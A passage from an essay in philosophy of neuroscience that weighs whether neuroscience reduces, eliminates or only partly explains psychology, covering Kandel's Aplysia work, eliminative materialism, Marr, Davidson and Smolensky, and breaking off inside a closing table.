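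Bickle accepts that neurons and networks exist and help explain other things, but he concludes from this research that for the behaviour these experiments measure, "the molecular pathways within and between specific neurons suffice". Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation would instead explain the behaviour through every layer, with molecules inside cells and cells inside circuits. Bickle (2022) later proposed a picture of the organism without levels, which he hopes will make the dispute over reduction unnecessary.

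Part of his evidence is how the scientists describe their own findings. Bourtchuladze and colleagues concluded that CREB-dependent gene activity is involved in mammalian long-term memory, and did not mention any layers between the two. This is fairly weak evidence, because saying that gene activity is involved in memory is a much more modest claim than saying it is enough to explain memory. Researchers who report a result about a molecule also have little reason to list everything else that memory requires. Other statements point the other way. In 1984, Robert Hawkins and Kandel wrote that they wanted to suggest how cognitive psychology might "begin to converge with neurobiology".

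The molecular explanation is also incomplete. Bickle notes that researchers disagree about which of CREB's later effects matter for memory. One likely way a synapse becomes stronger is that more receptors move into it, but as of 2021 nobody had shown that this movement depends on the genes CREB switches on.

### The trivial and the radical neuron doctrine

Gold and Stoljar question whether this kind of research reduces psychology. They distinguish two versions of the claim that neuroscience will explain the mind: the trivial neuron doctrine, in which "neuroscience" includes psychology, and the radical neuron doctrine, in which it means only the biology of the nervous system.

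Someone could defend the radical doctrine by arguing that if the best current neuroscientific explanations use only biological concepts, later ones probably will too. Gold and Stoljar test this inductive argument on Kandel's theory of learning in *Aplysia*, because neuroscientists widely regarded it as their best explanation of behaviour. They focus on classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another. If a light touch to the siphon comes just before a shock to the tail, the touch later produces a strong withdrawal. According to Kandel, the touch makes the sensory neuron fire just before the shock releases serotonin onto it. The calcium that entered the neuron as it fired makes it produce extra cAMP when the serotonin arrives, which strengthens its synapse more than the shock alone would.

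Gold and Stoljar say that this implements a psychological theory rather than reducing it. In a reduction, the lower theory could in principle do all the explaining alone, as the theory of molecular motion can for gases. In an implementation, the lower theory describes the machinery that carries out a function, but we need the higher theory to say what the function is. They compare this to colour vision, where some neurons respond to green light and are inhibited by red. In 1877 Ewald Hering proposed that the colours we see vary along a red–green axis, a blue–yellow axis and a black–white axis, which would explain why nothing looks reddish green. Gold and Stoljar think that without a theory like Hering's we could record from these neurons and still not understand what they do.

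An obvious reply is that a neuroscientist could describe conditioning as one stimulus, then another, then a stronger synapse, and never use a psychological word. They answer that conditioning is not that simple. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla, one group of rats received shocks only during a tone, and another received them during the tone and also at other times. Tone and shock occurred together in both groups, but only the first group learned to associate them. Rescorla concluded that animals learn when an event surprises them. The model he developed with Allan Wagner can be written, in simplified form, as

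change in V = k(λ − V),

where V is how strongly the animal expects a shock given everything around it, λ is the expectation that would match the shock it gets, and k is the speed of learning. If λ is 1 and k is 0.5, V goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and each shock teaches the animal less because it is less of a surprise. In the second group, the cage itself already led the rats to expect shocks, so the tone had little to add.

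Learning also depends on what the animal perceives. Birds that have learned to connect a red square with food will learn to peck at an outline shape that appears with the square. They learn this much more readily if the outline is a square than if it is a triangle.

Gold and Stoljar think this leaves the reductionist with a dilemma. If Kandel's theory explains only the pairing of two stimuli, it leaves out much of what psychologists have discovered about conditioning. If it is meant to fit whichever psychological theory turns out to be right, it cannot have reduced any of them, just as a theory of light that did not decide between waves and particles could not have reduced optics.

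The dilemma counts against calling Kandel's synaptic theory a complete reduction of conditioning, but it doesn't show that no neural theory could include surprise. Hawkins and Kandel had already proposed a larger circuit to explain two more complicated effects. One was second-order conditioning, the kind the birds showed, and the other was blocking, in which an animal that already expects a shock from one signal learns little about a second signal added to it. They called their arguments about effects nobody had yet tested in *Aplysia* entirely speculative. Dean Buonomano and colleagues simulated the circuit in 1990 and found that it could produce either effect but not both with the same settings. Their result counted against one neural model, and they went on to propose another, so this looks more like unfinished research than a limit on what neuroscience can explain.

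### Reductions that keep psychological concepts

In *The Churchlands' Neuron Doctrine*, John Sutton replies that Gold and Stoljar define both biology and reduction too narrowly. They treat even the idea of a reflex as too theoretical to belong to physiology alone, although physiologists have always described nervous systems partly by what their parts do. If every description of function belongs to psychology, hardly any neuroscience is purely biological, and the radical doctrine is false by definition. Sutton adds that the Churchlands do not hold the radical doctrine, since their explanations rely on psychological theories, including the theory of opposed colours.

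Sutton prefers an account of reduction that Kenneth Schaffner developed in detailed work on Kandel. Explanations like Kandel's combine statements about molecules, synapses, circuits and behaviour, and connect them at many points. The connections can be patchy, and some may hold only for one kind of animal. Many cases therefore fall between complete reduction and mere implementation, and neuroscience can revise some psychological concepts without replacing them all.

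Research on *Aplysia* offers examples of this. Gold and Stoljar themselves report Kandel's evidence that short-term and long-term memory lie on a continuum, and that conditioning is an elaboration of the mechanism for sensitization. Both findings bear on how psychologists should classify learning. Sutton's account describes the research better than a choice between two doctrines. But it brings reduction close to limited explanation, because a reductionist who accepts that psychological concepts may stay in the final theory has given up the radical doctrine's distinctive claim.

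### The circuits between molecule and behaviour

Sutton's defence assumes that the biological part of the explanation is sound. The physiologist David Parker doubts this. In *Neurobiological reduction* (2022), he argues that even a perfectly precise intervention can mislead us if we don't know the circuit around its target. Experimenters usually call a neuron necessary for a behaviour if silencing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. But another neuron may take over when the first is silenced, or the circuit may adjust to the loss, so a neuron that normally produces the behaviour can appear unnecessary.

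An intervention on a neuron can also leave the output unchanged even though the neuron affects it directly. Suppose neuron X inhibits the output neuron Y, and also inhibits neuron Z, which in turn inhibits Y. Let Y have an input of 10 and Z an input of 8, and let each inhibiting neuron subtract its activity from its target's input. If X is at 3, then Z is at 8 − 3 = 5 and Y is at 10 − 3 − 5 = 2. If we silence X, Z rises to 8 and Y is at 10 − 0 − 8 = 2, as before. Someone who watched only Y would conclude that X had no influence on it. Parker gets a similar result from a small circuit of model neurons. When he adds feedback to the circuit, stronger inhibition can make the output swing up and down instead of simply falling.

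The standard explanation of the slug's reflex simplifies the circuit. The synapse that Kandel's laboratory studied runs directly from sensory to motor neurons, but other neurons also connect the two. Louis-Eric Trudeau and Vincent Castellucci estimated in 1993 that the direct connection contributed about 25 per cent of the effect. Igor Antonov and colleagues put it at 55 per cent in 1999, and attributed the rest to changes in the neurons in between. Even on the higher estimate, the best-known part of the explanation leaves out almost half of the effect.

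This objection weakens the claim that molecular pathways suffice more than the claim that CREB matters. An unnoticed side effect would not easily explain why mice forgot a chamber but remembered a tone, or why killing selected neurons removed a fear when killing random ones did not. Parker does not think molecular detail is irrelevant. But if the same change to a neuron can raise the output of one circuit and leave another's unchanged, we need to know the circuit to explain what the change did.

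### What a successful intervention leaves unexplained

The motor neurons that move the slug's gill would also pass Bickle and Silva's tests as an explanation of why the gill withdraws. They are active during the withdrawal, silencing them would weaken or stop it, and driving them produces it. But they explain little about why the gill withdraws further in a slug that has been shocked than in one that has not. To explain the learning, researchers had to find what differed between trained and untrained animals, and most of the differences they found were in the sensory neurons.

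CREB helps explain only part of that difference. It helps explain why a memory lasts days instead of minutes, but it plays much the same role when a slug becomes sensitized and when a mouse learns to fear a tone or to find a platform. So CREB cannot explain why one animal fears a tone and another swims to a certain spot. To explain that, we need to know which neurons changed, what they connect to, and what happened to the animal in training.

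Similarly, in the toy network that recommends whether to take an umbrella, setting unit A to zero removes the recommendation. If a researcher then removes both inputs and sets A back to 1.0 by hand, the recommendation returns. A is therefore necessary for the recommendation in the first case and sufficient in the second, but she can't learn from either test whether A responds to the sky, the forecast or both.

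She can find out by changing the inputs one at a time. The dark sky alone gives A an activity of 0.6, which is enough for a recommendation, and the forecast alone gives it 0.4, which is not. She could also have read this from the weights, but only if she already knew which input stood for the sky and which for the forecast.

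## Elimination: neuroscience replaces psychology

Reductionists hope to find the brain states that beliefs and desires consist of. Eliminative materialists expect the search to fail, because they think that there are probably no beliefs or desires to find. Their argument has four premises:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory about the inner causes of behaviour, so it could be false.
2. It is in fact badly wrong about those causes.
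3. Nothing in a mature neuroscience will resemble beliefs and desires closely enough for scientists to identify the two.
4. If nothing in a better theory matches what a badly mistaken theory described, we should conclude that those things do not exist, as chemists did with phlogiston and physicists with caloric.

It would follow that there are no beliefs or desires. The second premise could not establish this without the third. Ancient astronomers were badly wrong about the stars, which they thought were on a great sphere turning around the Earth. Modern astronomers can still identify something as the stars but nothing as the sphere, so we say that the stars exist and the sphere does not.

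According to William Lycan, nobody accepts the conclusion without qualification, and its best-known defenders have endorsed it only as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

### Phlogiston and caloric

Chemists could not say that phlogiston had turned out to be oxygen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, phlogiston theory had even the direction of the process wrong, since it held that burning releases phlogiston, when in fact burning adds oxygen.

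Caloric was a fluid that supposedly flowed from hotter bodies to colder ones. When physicists came to understand heat as energy, they abandoned caloric instead of identifying it with kinetic energy, and Patricia Churchland cites this as a case of outright replacement. Caloric supposedly could not be created or destroyed, so two objects rubbed together should eventually run out of it, but they produce heat for as long as the rubbing continues.

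When physics dropped caloric, the fluid that heat was thought to be, it kept temperature. A new theory can therefore keep some of an old theory's concepts and drop others. Whether beliefs are more like temperature or caloric depends on how much of what we say about them is true of something in the brain.

### The evidence against folk psychology

Early eliminativists wrote mostly about sensations. In 1963 Paul Feyerabend argued that common sense treats mental states as essentially non-physical, so if everything is physical, there are no mental states as common sense understands them. This argument fails if everyday talk about pain leaves open what pain is, as Place had argued. Richard Rorty said in 1965 both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* credits Lycan and George Pappas with showing,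 in 1972, that an eliminativist has to choose between these claims, because if the word "pain" refers to a brain process, then there are pains.

Paul Churchland applied the view to beliefs and desires in 1981. He argued that folk psychology has a poor record as a theory because it explains almost nothing about why we sleep, what mental illness is, why some people are more intelligent than others, or how someone runs to the spot where a ball will come down. He thought its failure to explain learning was especially serious. Folk psychology treats learning as storing propositional attitudes, but a baby first has to learn how to form and store them, and that learning must work some other way. Fodor avoids this problem by supposing that babies are born with an inner language, an idea Churchland rejects.

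Churchland also complained that folk psychology has made no progress. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but now explain only humans and the higher animals this way. Even there, he said, we do hardly better than Sophocles did. Finally, he argued that physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and physiology fit together into a single account of human beings that does not include folk psychology. He concluded only that folk psychology is a "serious candidate for outright elimination".

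Some of this evidence is weak. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied that a theory can leave many things unexplained without being false, and people never used folk psychology much to explain sleep. People no longer attribute beliefs and desires to the wind and the sea, but that change may simply have corrected a mistake about which things have minds. Churchland also overlooks scientific psychology when he charges folk psychology with stagnation. McCauley points to attribution theory, which concerns how people explain one another's behaviour, and to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns conflicts among a person's attitudes. Both theories appeal to beliefs and desires as freely as folk psychology does. The lack of connection with the other sciences seems the most serious of Churchland's complaints, because it bears directly on the third premise.

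### Looking for a match in the brain

Patricia Churchland argued that folk psychology is a theory about sentences. We identify a belief by a sentence, such as "It will rain", and explain how one belief leads to another by the logical relations between their sentences. If this is how thinking works, the brain must operate on something like sentences. But babies and people who have lost their language also behave intelligently, and it would be surprising if human intelligence had completely different causes from a baboon's. In *Neurophilosophy* (1986) she added that it is hard to see where the brain could contain anything structured like a sentence.

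Paul Churchland later proposed an alternative, that brains represent things by patterns of activity across many neurons and compute by turning one pattern into another. The toy umbrella network does this when it turns the inputs (1.0, 0.5) into the activation vector (1.0, 0) by multiplying and adding, without applying a rule of logic. Churchland thought such vectors differ from beliefs at least as much as oxygen differs from phlogiston.

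The mismatch may only reflect the level at which we describe the system. Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that a computer's circuits are also the wrong place to look for the symbols its program manipulates. The mismatch supports elimination only if it remains at every level of description. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon later argued that it does in some artificial networks, because these contain no separate beliefs. Folk psychology also may not require sentences in the head. Daniel Dennett objected that refuting Fodor's theory of an inner language is a strange way to refute folk psychology.

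In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich objected to the way we classify beliefs by what they are about, which he thought too vague for science and unworkable for very young children and people with severe mental illness. If a three-year-old says that her grandmother is ill but has little idea what illness is, it is unclear whether she believes what an adult would believe. Stich proposed that psychologists classify inner states by their form and their causal properties instead. But he noted that this would not prove that beliefs do not exist, since chairs exist even though they are not a useful scientific category.

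Functionalists also reply to the mismatch by arguing that a belief is whatever state plays a certain causal role, so it doesn't matter if neuroscience has no corresponding category. Churchland answered with an analogy to alchemy. Alchemists thought metals shine and melt because of a spirit called mercury. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" as a functional state, such as the tendency to shine, to melt when heated and so on. He could then have said that alchemy describes a level of organisation that chemistry cannot undermine.

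The story shows that functionalists cannot rescue a theory just by calling its states functional, since anyone could rescue any theory that way. But it doesn't show that folk psychology is as bad a theory as alchemy, which depends partly on how well folk psychology predicts what people do.

### Whether the view refutes itself

Many philosophers have objected that nobody can consistently defend eliminativism. To assert something sincerely is to express a belief, so anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. C. D. Broad made a similar objection in 1925 to the idea that mental terms apply to nothing. He argued that this would mean we are mistaken about our minds, and that a mistake is itself a mental state.

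Eliminativists reply that the objection assumes what is in dispute. The principle that an assertion expresses a belief belongs to folk psychology, and they expect a better theory to explain assertion differently. Patricia Churchland parodied the objection by imagining a seventeenth-century vitalist, who holds that living things contain a vital spirit. When someone denies this, the vitalist answers that if the denial were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would be meaningless.

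Paul Boghossian gave a more careful version of the objection. He argued that the reasons for denying that mental states have content apply equally to sentences. If sentences have no content, none of them is true or false, so the eliminativist cannot say that folk psychology is false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that this shows at most that eliminativism is implausible, since an eliminativist could try to explain language without using truth conditions.

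Together the two versions show how much the eliminativist has left to explain, though neither refutes eliminativism. Biologists eventually explained the difference between a living speaker and a dead one without mentioning vital spirit, but nobody has yet explained how an assertion differs from a mere noise without mentioning belief, intention or meaning.

### Success in prediction

We predict people well by assuming they have beliefs and desires. In Patricia Churchland's example, a bus driver hears the bell, believes a passenger wants to get off, wants to let the passenger off, and therefore stops. Fodor and others have argued that the best explanation of why such predictions succeed is that folk psychology is roughly true.

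Eliminativists answer that a false theory can seem successful for a long time, because people discount its failures until they have an alternative. Paul Churchland says that alchemists did have some control over their materials, but owed it more to skills they had learned as apprentices than to their theory. Similarly, familiarity might explain why we can predict what our friends will do. It doesn't explain so well why we can predict that a stranger who reads that a meeting has moved to Thursday at six will turn up then. We can predict this from what the message means and what she wants.

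Churchland also imagined a future neuroscience that would explain why folk psychology works. This theory would describe the brain's states as solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence that someone confidently accepts would be a one-dimensional projection of such a shape, like a shadow on a wall. The sentence would be useful because it carries some information about the state, but it would leave most of the state out.

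This would explain the success, but it makes elimination less attractive. If "It will rain" reliably picks out a state that makes a woman take her umbrella, we could call that state her belief and say that the sentence describes it crudely. Churchland would object that the laws of the new theory mention no such states. But chemists gave up phlogiston because the word described nothing, even crudely, so the comparison with phlogiston does not settle whether we should give up beliefs.

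Many people also feel that they observe their own beliefs directly. Patricia Churchland replies that ancient observers felt that they saw the sphere of the heavens turning, and that psychologists have found that people can be confident but wrong about why they made a choice. This evidence shows that we can be mistaken about which belief or desire led to a choice, but it is much weaker evidence that no belief or desire did.

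### Whether folk psychology is a theory

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed that we predict other people's behaviour by simulation, imagining ourselves in their position and seeing what we would decide. Others say that when we attribute beliefs, we are judging how rational a person is or describing patterns in behaviour, not guessing at hidden causes.

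The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that eliminativists don't need folk psychology to be a theory. They need only claim that something has to meet certain requirements to count as a belief, and that nothing comes close to meeting them. We can deny that cherubs exist, for example, even though they belong to no scientific theory. Treating folk psychology as simulation does not avoid the problem either, because the person simulating has to imagine someone else's beliefs and desires, which might not exist.

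Churchland also answers the claim that folk psychology sets standards of rationality. He argues that the rule that people tend to believe what follows from their other beliefs only describes people, even though it relies on logical relations between propositions. The gas law similarly relies on arithmetical relations between numbers, and it sets no standards for gases. The rule about belief looks like a standard because we happen to value logical consistency. Nobody values the folk-psychological rule that people are shattered when they get bad news about something they care deeply about. I think Churchland is right about the rules, but his answer doesn't explain why we criticise a person who breaks the rule about belief and never criticise a gas.

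The claim that belief is a pattern in behaviour is harder for eliminativists to answer. If having a belief only requires behaving in a certain pattern, people plainly have beliefs, and no discovery about neurons could show otherwise. This protects folk psychology from elimination but limits what it can explain, because a pattern in someone's behaviour is not an inner cause of that behaviour.

### Revision instead of elimination

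Even if folk psychology is partly wrong, we may only need to correct it. John Bickle argued for this middle position, called revisionary materialism, in 1992. On this view, neuroscience will substantially change the notion of belief, and may lead us to drop some parts of folk psychology while confirming others.

The choice between revision and elimination depends on which features we take to be essential to a belief. If neuroscientists found states that guide action much as beliefs should but match no particular sentence, it would be natural to conclude that beliefs exist and some philosophers had been wrong about their structure. If no inner state both carried information about things like the weather and guided action, elimination would be much more plausible. Horgan, George Graham and others think folk psychology requires so little that elimination is possible but unlikely.

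Stich himself came to doubt that the question has a clear answer. To say that there are no beliefs is to say that the word "belief" refers to nothing, and he could find no principled way to decide how wrong a theory must be before its words stop referring. This difficulty matters most for theories that are partly right and partly wrong. We know that "demon" refers to nothing, even though we have no agreed theory of reference. But on present evidence, our everyday theory of belief seems to be partly right and partly wrong, which is a problem for eliminativists.

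The Churchlands also moderated their position. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, found that Paul Churchland had relaxed his eliminativism at various points, though he remained unsympathetic to folk psychology.

### Theories at the same level and at different levels

All these objections concern folk psychology in particular. In *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, McCauley (1986) challenges the fourth premise on historical grounds. He accepts that some pairs of theories match very badly but denies that scientists must always give one up. He borrows William Wimsatt's distinction between pairs of successive theories in the same science and pairs of theories that two sciences hold at the same time about different levels.

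Successive theories at the same level are rivals, so scientists drop the older one if it matches the newer one badly. If the two match well, they keep the older one as an approximation, as they did with Newton's mechanics.

Newton's mechanics closely matches Einstein's, but it is always slightly wrong by Einstein's standards. A higher-level theory that closely matches a lower-level one, however, can sometimes give exactly the right result, because it sums up everything at the lower level that makes a difference. It also saves an enormous amount of work, since solving even a simple problem about a gas would otherwise mean tracking each molecule. If the higher-level and lower-level theories match badly, the higher-level theory becomes harder to do without, because we then have no other practical way to describe the regularities it covers.

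McCauley claims that the history of science, especially since the late nineteenth century, contains no large-scale elimination of a higher-level theory by a lower-level one once the higher-level science is well established. A well-established science, in his sense, has its own methods, instruments, journals, university departments and funding. He thinks such eliminations don't happen because a mature science's theories and research traditions largely define it, so eliminating them could mean eliminating the science. Scientists have little reason to want that, because they often use findings from one level to suggest and test ideas at another. McCauley defends explanatory pluralism, the view that both sciences keep some independence.

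The Churchlands' own examples fit this pattern. Their joint paper discusses Kepler's laws, the gas law, classical chemistry, Newton's mechanics and phlogiston. Only phlogiston was eliminated by its successor, and that was a change within chemistry.

Caloric fits less neatly with McCauley's claim that theories eliminate only rivals at their own level. He classes it with phlogiston, but the theory that replaced caloric explains a body's heat by the motion of its molecules, which are parts of the body. He could reply that caloric was also a theory of what hot bodies contain, so the two theories competed at one level. But if we assign two theories to the same level because one eliminated the other, no elimination could ever count against his claim.

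### Whether the argument protects folk psychology

McCauley's argument gives good reason to think that neuroscience will not eliminate scientific psychology. Psychologists have a long experimental tradition, and neuroscientists rely on its results. Folk psychology has no laboratories or journals, so the historical pattern behind the argument does not directly cover it. And if folk psychology is a theory of the inner causes of behaviour, it competes with neuroscience much as the caloric theory of heat competed with the theory that heat is molecular motion.

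McCauley defends folk psychology indirectly. Social and cognitive psychologists use beliefs and desires in their own theories, so neuroscientists cannot simply eliminate these notions and keep the rest of psychology. But he grants that much of folk psychology may eventually disappear from scientific explanation. He expects this to happen gradually, mainly through progress within psychology, with neuroscience contributing by influencing psychologists. He compares this to physicists' move from Aristotle's natural motions to Newton's laws. Ordinary people might still talk about beliefs, just as many still have pre-Newtonian intuitions about how objects move.

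McCauley's argument is mostly about which science would eliminate beliefs. It gives us good reason not to expect neuroscience to replace psychology suddenly, but it does not show that beliefs exist. If psychologists themselves found that no inner state does what beliefs are meant to do, it would follow that there are no beliefs, just as it would if neuroscientists had found this.

### Splitting memory without eliminating it

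Scientists can also drop or divide a single category, such as memory, without rejecting psychology as a whole. Patricia Churchland wrote in 1986 that "remembering stands to go the way of impetus", the inner force that medieval physicists thought kept a thrown object moving.

There is good evidence for more than one kind of memory. Psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds information for immediate use, from long-term memory. Some patients have trouble holding words in mind for a short time, and experiments with healthy people show that a distracting task can disturb one kind of memory more than another. Such experiments also show that working memory has separate parts for words and for what we see. The mice without two forms of CREB provide similar evidence, since only their long-term memory was impaired.

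But none of this shows that nobody remembers anything. When physicists gave up impetus, they also stopped claiming that a flying arrow contains any, whereas psychologists who divide memory into kinds can still say that a mouse remembers where the platform is, and can say more exactly which kind of memory it is using. McCauley cites William Hirst and Michael Gazzaniga, who agreed with Churchland that there is probably no single faculty of memory but did not think that dividing memory must lead to eliminating it.

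William Ramsey calls this sort of change "kind dissolution". For comparison, botanists have no use for the category "weed", because it groups unrelated plants by whether gardeners want them, but the plants are real. Paul Griffiths has argued that the category of emotion combines quick automatic responses such as fear with more complex states such as jealousy, and that scientists should study them separately. Philosophers disagree about whether a mixed category is always bad for science, but even if it is, dividing the category of emotion would not show that nobody is afraid.

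"Belief" might divide in the same way, perhaps into things a person would say and expectations that guide her movements but that she cannot state. This would be an important discovery about belief, but it would not be evidence that the woman with the umbrella had no belief about the rain.

### Looking for beliefs inside a system

If eliminativists are right, the internals of a system fully explain its behaviour, but not through beliefs and desires. A scientist studying a brain or a network should then describe its internal states in whatever terms best predict how they change, rather than search for beliefs. Those terms can still include representation. *The Churchlands' Neuron Doctrine* notes that the models of learning and memory that Patricia Churchland helped develop rely on it heavily.

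Eliminativism still allows researchers to use psychological words today. Patricia Churchland thought neuroscientists would need folk psychology to get started, and that working upwards from physiology alone would be folly. She compared folk psychology to a ladder they could kick away after climbing it.

A search for beliefs might also appear to succeed when there are none. Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air" and could recognise it by how brightly a candle burned in it. His test worked, although phlogiston does not exist. Similarly, a researcher might find an activation vector that reliably appears when rain is likely, and call it the network's belief that it will rain. The vector would be real, and changing it might change the output, but it still might not be a belief. To find out, she would have to check whether the vector does what a belief does, such as leading to different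 actions when the system has different goals. In the toy network, (1.0, 0) always leads the network to recommend taking an umbrella, even for someone who enjoys getting wet.

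## Limited explanation: neuroscience accounts for part of psychology

Reductionists and eliminativists both expect neuroscience to explain, eventually, everything that psychology set out to explain. They disagree about whether psychology will turn out to have been right. Defenders of limited explanation expect neuroscience to explain only part of it, but they have different parts in mind, and the name covers at least four claims:

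- Limits of domain: neuroscience can explain some abilities, such as early vision, but not others, such as general reasoning.
- Limits of aspect: neuroscience can explain how a brain does something, but not what it is doing or why.
- Limits of coverage: neuroscience can explain particular cases, but these do not add up to a reduction of psychology.
- Limits of accuracy: psychological theories hold only approximately, and a lower-level theory explains when they hold and how well.

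A philosopher can accept any of these and reject the others. For example, someone who expects neuroscience to explain every human ability may still think the laws of psychology are approximate.

### Abilities that neuroscience may not explain

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor divided the mind into input systems and central systems. Input systems, such as vision and speech recognition, work fast and automatically and use only a restricted store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the knowledge that they are equal does not reach the system that judges their length.

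Central systems decide what to believe, and anything a person knows might be relevant. The woman with the umbrella might stop trusting the forecast after noticing that the newspaper is yesterday's. Fodor thought that a system that uses a fixed set of information can have fixed wiring, and that brain damage can destroy it while sparing other systems, as when a stroke takes away someone's speech. But in his view, if any belief can bear on any other, there may be no stable wiring for neuroscience to find. He remarked that nobody had discovered a brain centre for modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p then q" and "p".

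This argument has a gap, because a mechanism can be spread across the whole brain. Large language models can use facts from almost any subject to answer a question, so networks of simple units can apparently do something like what Fodor's central systems do. Building such a network does not explain how it works, however. Fodor also did not expect psychology to explain these systems better than neuroscience would. He proposed, half seriously, a law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. If he was right, general reasoning is a problem for both sciences, and it gives us no reason to think that psychological theory explains what neuroscience cannot.

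### What a system computes, and why

Marr's three levels suggest a limit on what neuroscience can explain, even in early vision. In *Vision* (1982), he used a cash register to illustrate the top level, which concerns what a system computes and why. To see why the register adds instead of multiplying, we have to think about shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should get the customer's money back, and the total should not change if the goods reach the till in a different order or are paid for in two batches. Addition meets these requirements, but we could not learn any of them by studying the register's wheels or circuits.

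Marr thought that cells early in the visual system do a calculation that helps to find edges. In a simplified version, each cell adds the brightness on its left to the brightness on its right and subtracts twice the brightness at its own position. Suppose the brightness at six neighbouring points is

2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8.

The four middle cells then give 0, 6, −6 and 0. The output changes sign where the brightness jumps. A physiologist who recorded from every cell could work out the formula, but to explain why an eye should calculate it, she would also need to know that a sudden change in brightness often marks the edge of an object.

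That is a fact about light and surfaces, so it is missing from physiology, but it doesn't belong to psychology either. Marr's point counts against the radical neuron doctrine, which allows explanations only from the biology of the nervous system, but not against a neuroscience that also studies what brains are for. Patricia Churchland accepted much of this. Hochstein quotes her as writing that neuroscience needs psychology to specify what the system does, and psychology needs neuroscience to check whether the specification is right.

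*What Can the Mind Tell Us About the Brain?* makes the stronger claim that psychology must lead the study of mental function because it supplies the descriptions that guide brain research. Its case studies of perception and memory suggest that psychology did lead. But the order of discovery is weak evidence about whether one theory will reduce to another. Physicists had the gas law before they had a molecular theory, and they still reduced the law to that theory.

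### Reasons and strict laws

Davidson's argument concerns a different aspect of behaviour, the reasons for which people act. In "Mental Events" (1970) he defended three claims:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, as when the woman's belief about the rain makes her arm move.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law with no exceptions and no clause such as "other things being equal".
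3. No strict laws connect mental events with physical ones.

These claims seem to conflict, but Davidson used them to argue that minds are physical. If the woman's belief causes her arm to move, a strict law must cover the two events. He thought only physics has strict laws, so the belief must also have a physical description. Each mental event that has physical effects is therefore a physical event, even though no strict law links types of mental events to types of physical events.

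The reason for the third claim is that we attribute beliefs partly by how well they fit together. Suppose the woman's brain is in a state that has always accompanied the belief that it will rain, but she hangs out the washing, leaves her umbrella at home and tells a neighbour it will stay dry. We would conclude that the brain state does not always accompany that belief. Under a strict law we could not conclude this, because we would have to attribute the belief whatever else she thought and did. According to Davidson, physiology has no counterpart to the requirement that a person's beliefs make sense together.

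If this is right, it is a serious problem for Nagel's model of reduction, which needs dependable bridge laws, but much less of a problem for mechanistic explanation. Neuroscientists have few strict laws. They use CREB to explain why memories last, even though it helps only when a great many other things in the cell are working. They could explain beliefs with equally imperfect generalisations.

### Patches of explanation

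Schaffner (2006) argues in *Reduction* that sweeping reductions of one branch of science to another are largely a myth. A few exist in physics, but they depend on special conditions. In biology he finds only "fragmentary patchy explanations" instead, though he thinks some of them are good enough to win Nobel Prizes.

Schaffner's example is the feeding behaviour of a tiny worm. Some strains feed alone and others gather in clumps, and geneticists traced much of the difference to a single amino acid in one receptor. Later work identified some of the neurons involved. According to Schaffner, this research has both reductive and non-reductive features. It also covers very little compared with the gas law, a single equation that applies to every gas that is thin enough.

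Explaining one patch of psychology with neuroscience is little evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Hochstein describes how Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini raised this objection to Bickle, arguing that molecules explain a memory only because they are in particular neural structures, and that finding those structures takes more than molecular biology. Hochstein then applies the objection to Boone and Piccinini, who expect a complete account in which every level consists of neurons or their parts. He thinks this account will be partial too, because behaviour also depends on a person's history, development and environment.

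Sometimes the categories of the two sciences also don't match. Psychologists distinguish memory for general facts, for particular episodes, and for the events of one's own life. Weiskopf reports that researchers first expected to find each kind in its own part of the brain, but that Hana Burianova and her colleagues found the same network of areas active when people retrieved any of the three. Classifying memories by where the brain handles them would therefore seem to give one kind instead of three.

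This evidence isn't conclusive, because brain scans average over very many neurons, and the same area could contain different patterns for different kinds of memory. The same caution applies to any limit on how much of psychology neuroscience explains, since such limits describe only what has been explained so far, and parts that are now explained separately may later be connected.

### Psychology as an approximation

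*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) compares two ways of modelling the mind. In a symbolic model, a program applies rules to symbols, each of which stands for something a person could name, such as coffee or voltage. In a connectionist model, simple units pass numbers to one another, as in the toy umbrella network, and a nameable concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units. Smolensky proposes that intuitive abilities, including perception, fluent speech and most skills, can be described exactly only in terms of the units, and that any description of them in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Descriptions in terms of concepts come much closer to being exact when people consciously follow rules, as beginners do.

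He places his units at a level between neurons and concepts, and hopes that neuroscientists will one day show that a network of such units approximates the brain well.

Smolensky and Mary Riley built a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance goes up. No unit in the network contains Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance). Some units represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each of the others represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. The network searches, partly at random, for the state that best fits all its connections.

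We can simplify this by giving a state one point for each quantity that agrees with the nearest lawful combination. Suppose we fix the resistance as "up" and the voltage as "same". If the network settles on "down" for the current, all three quantities agree with Ohm's law and the score is 3. If it settles on "up", the nearest lawful combination is one in which the voltage rises too, so the score is 2. Given enough time, the network reaches 3 and seems to be applying Ohm's law. If we stop it early, it may be at 2. If we fix the resistance and the current as "up" and the voltage as "same", which is impossible under Ohm's law, the best available score is 2, and the network still settles there.

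A psychologist who gave the network only solvable problems and plenty of time would say that it follows Ohm's law. She would predict its answers perfectly but could not explain the mistakes it makes when it has too little time.

Smolensky calls his position "limitivist" and sets it among other views of how symbolic and connectionist theories are related. In simplified form, they are:

| Position | Symbolic theories | Connectionist theories |
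|---|---|---|
| Eliminativist (only neural theories survive) | No scientific value | No scientific value |
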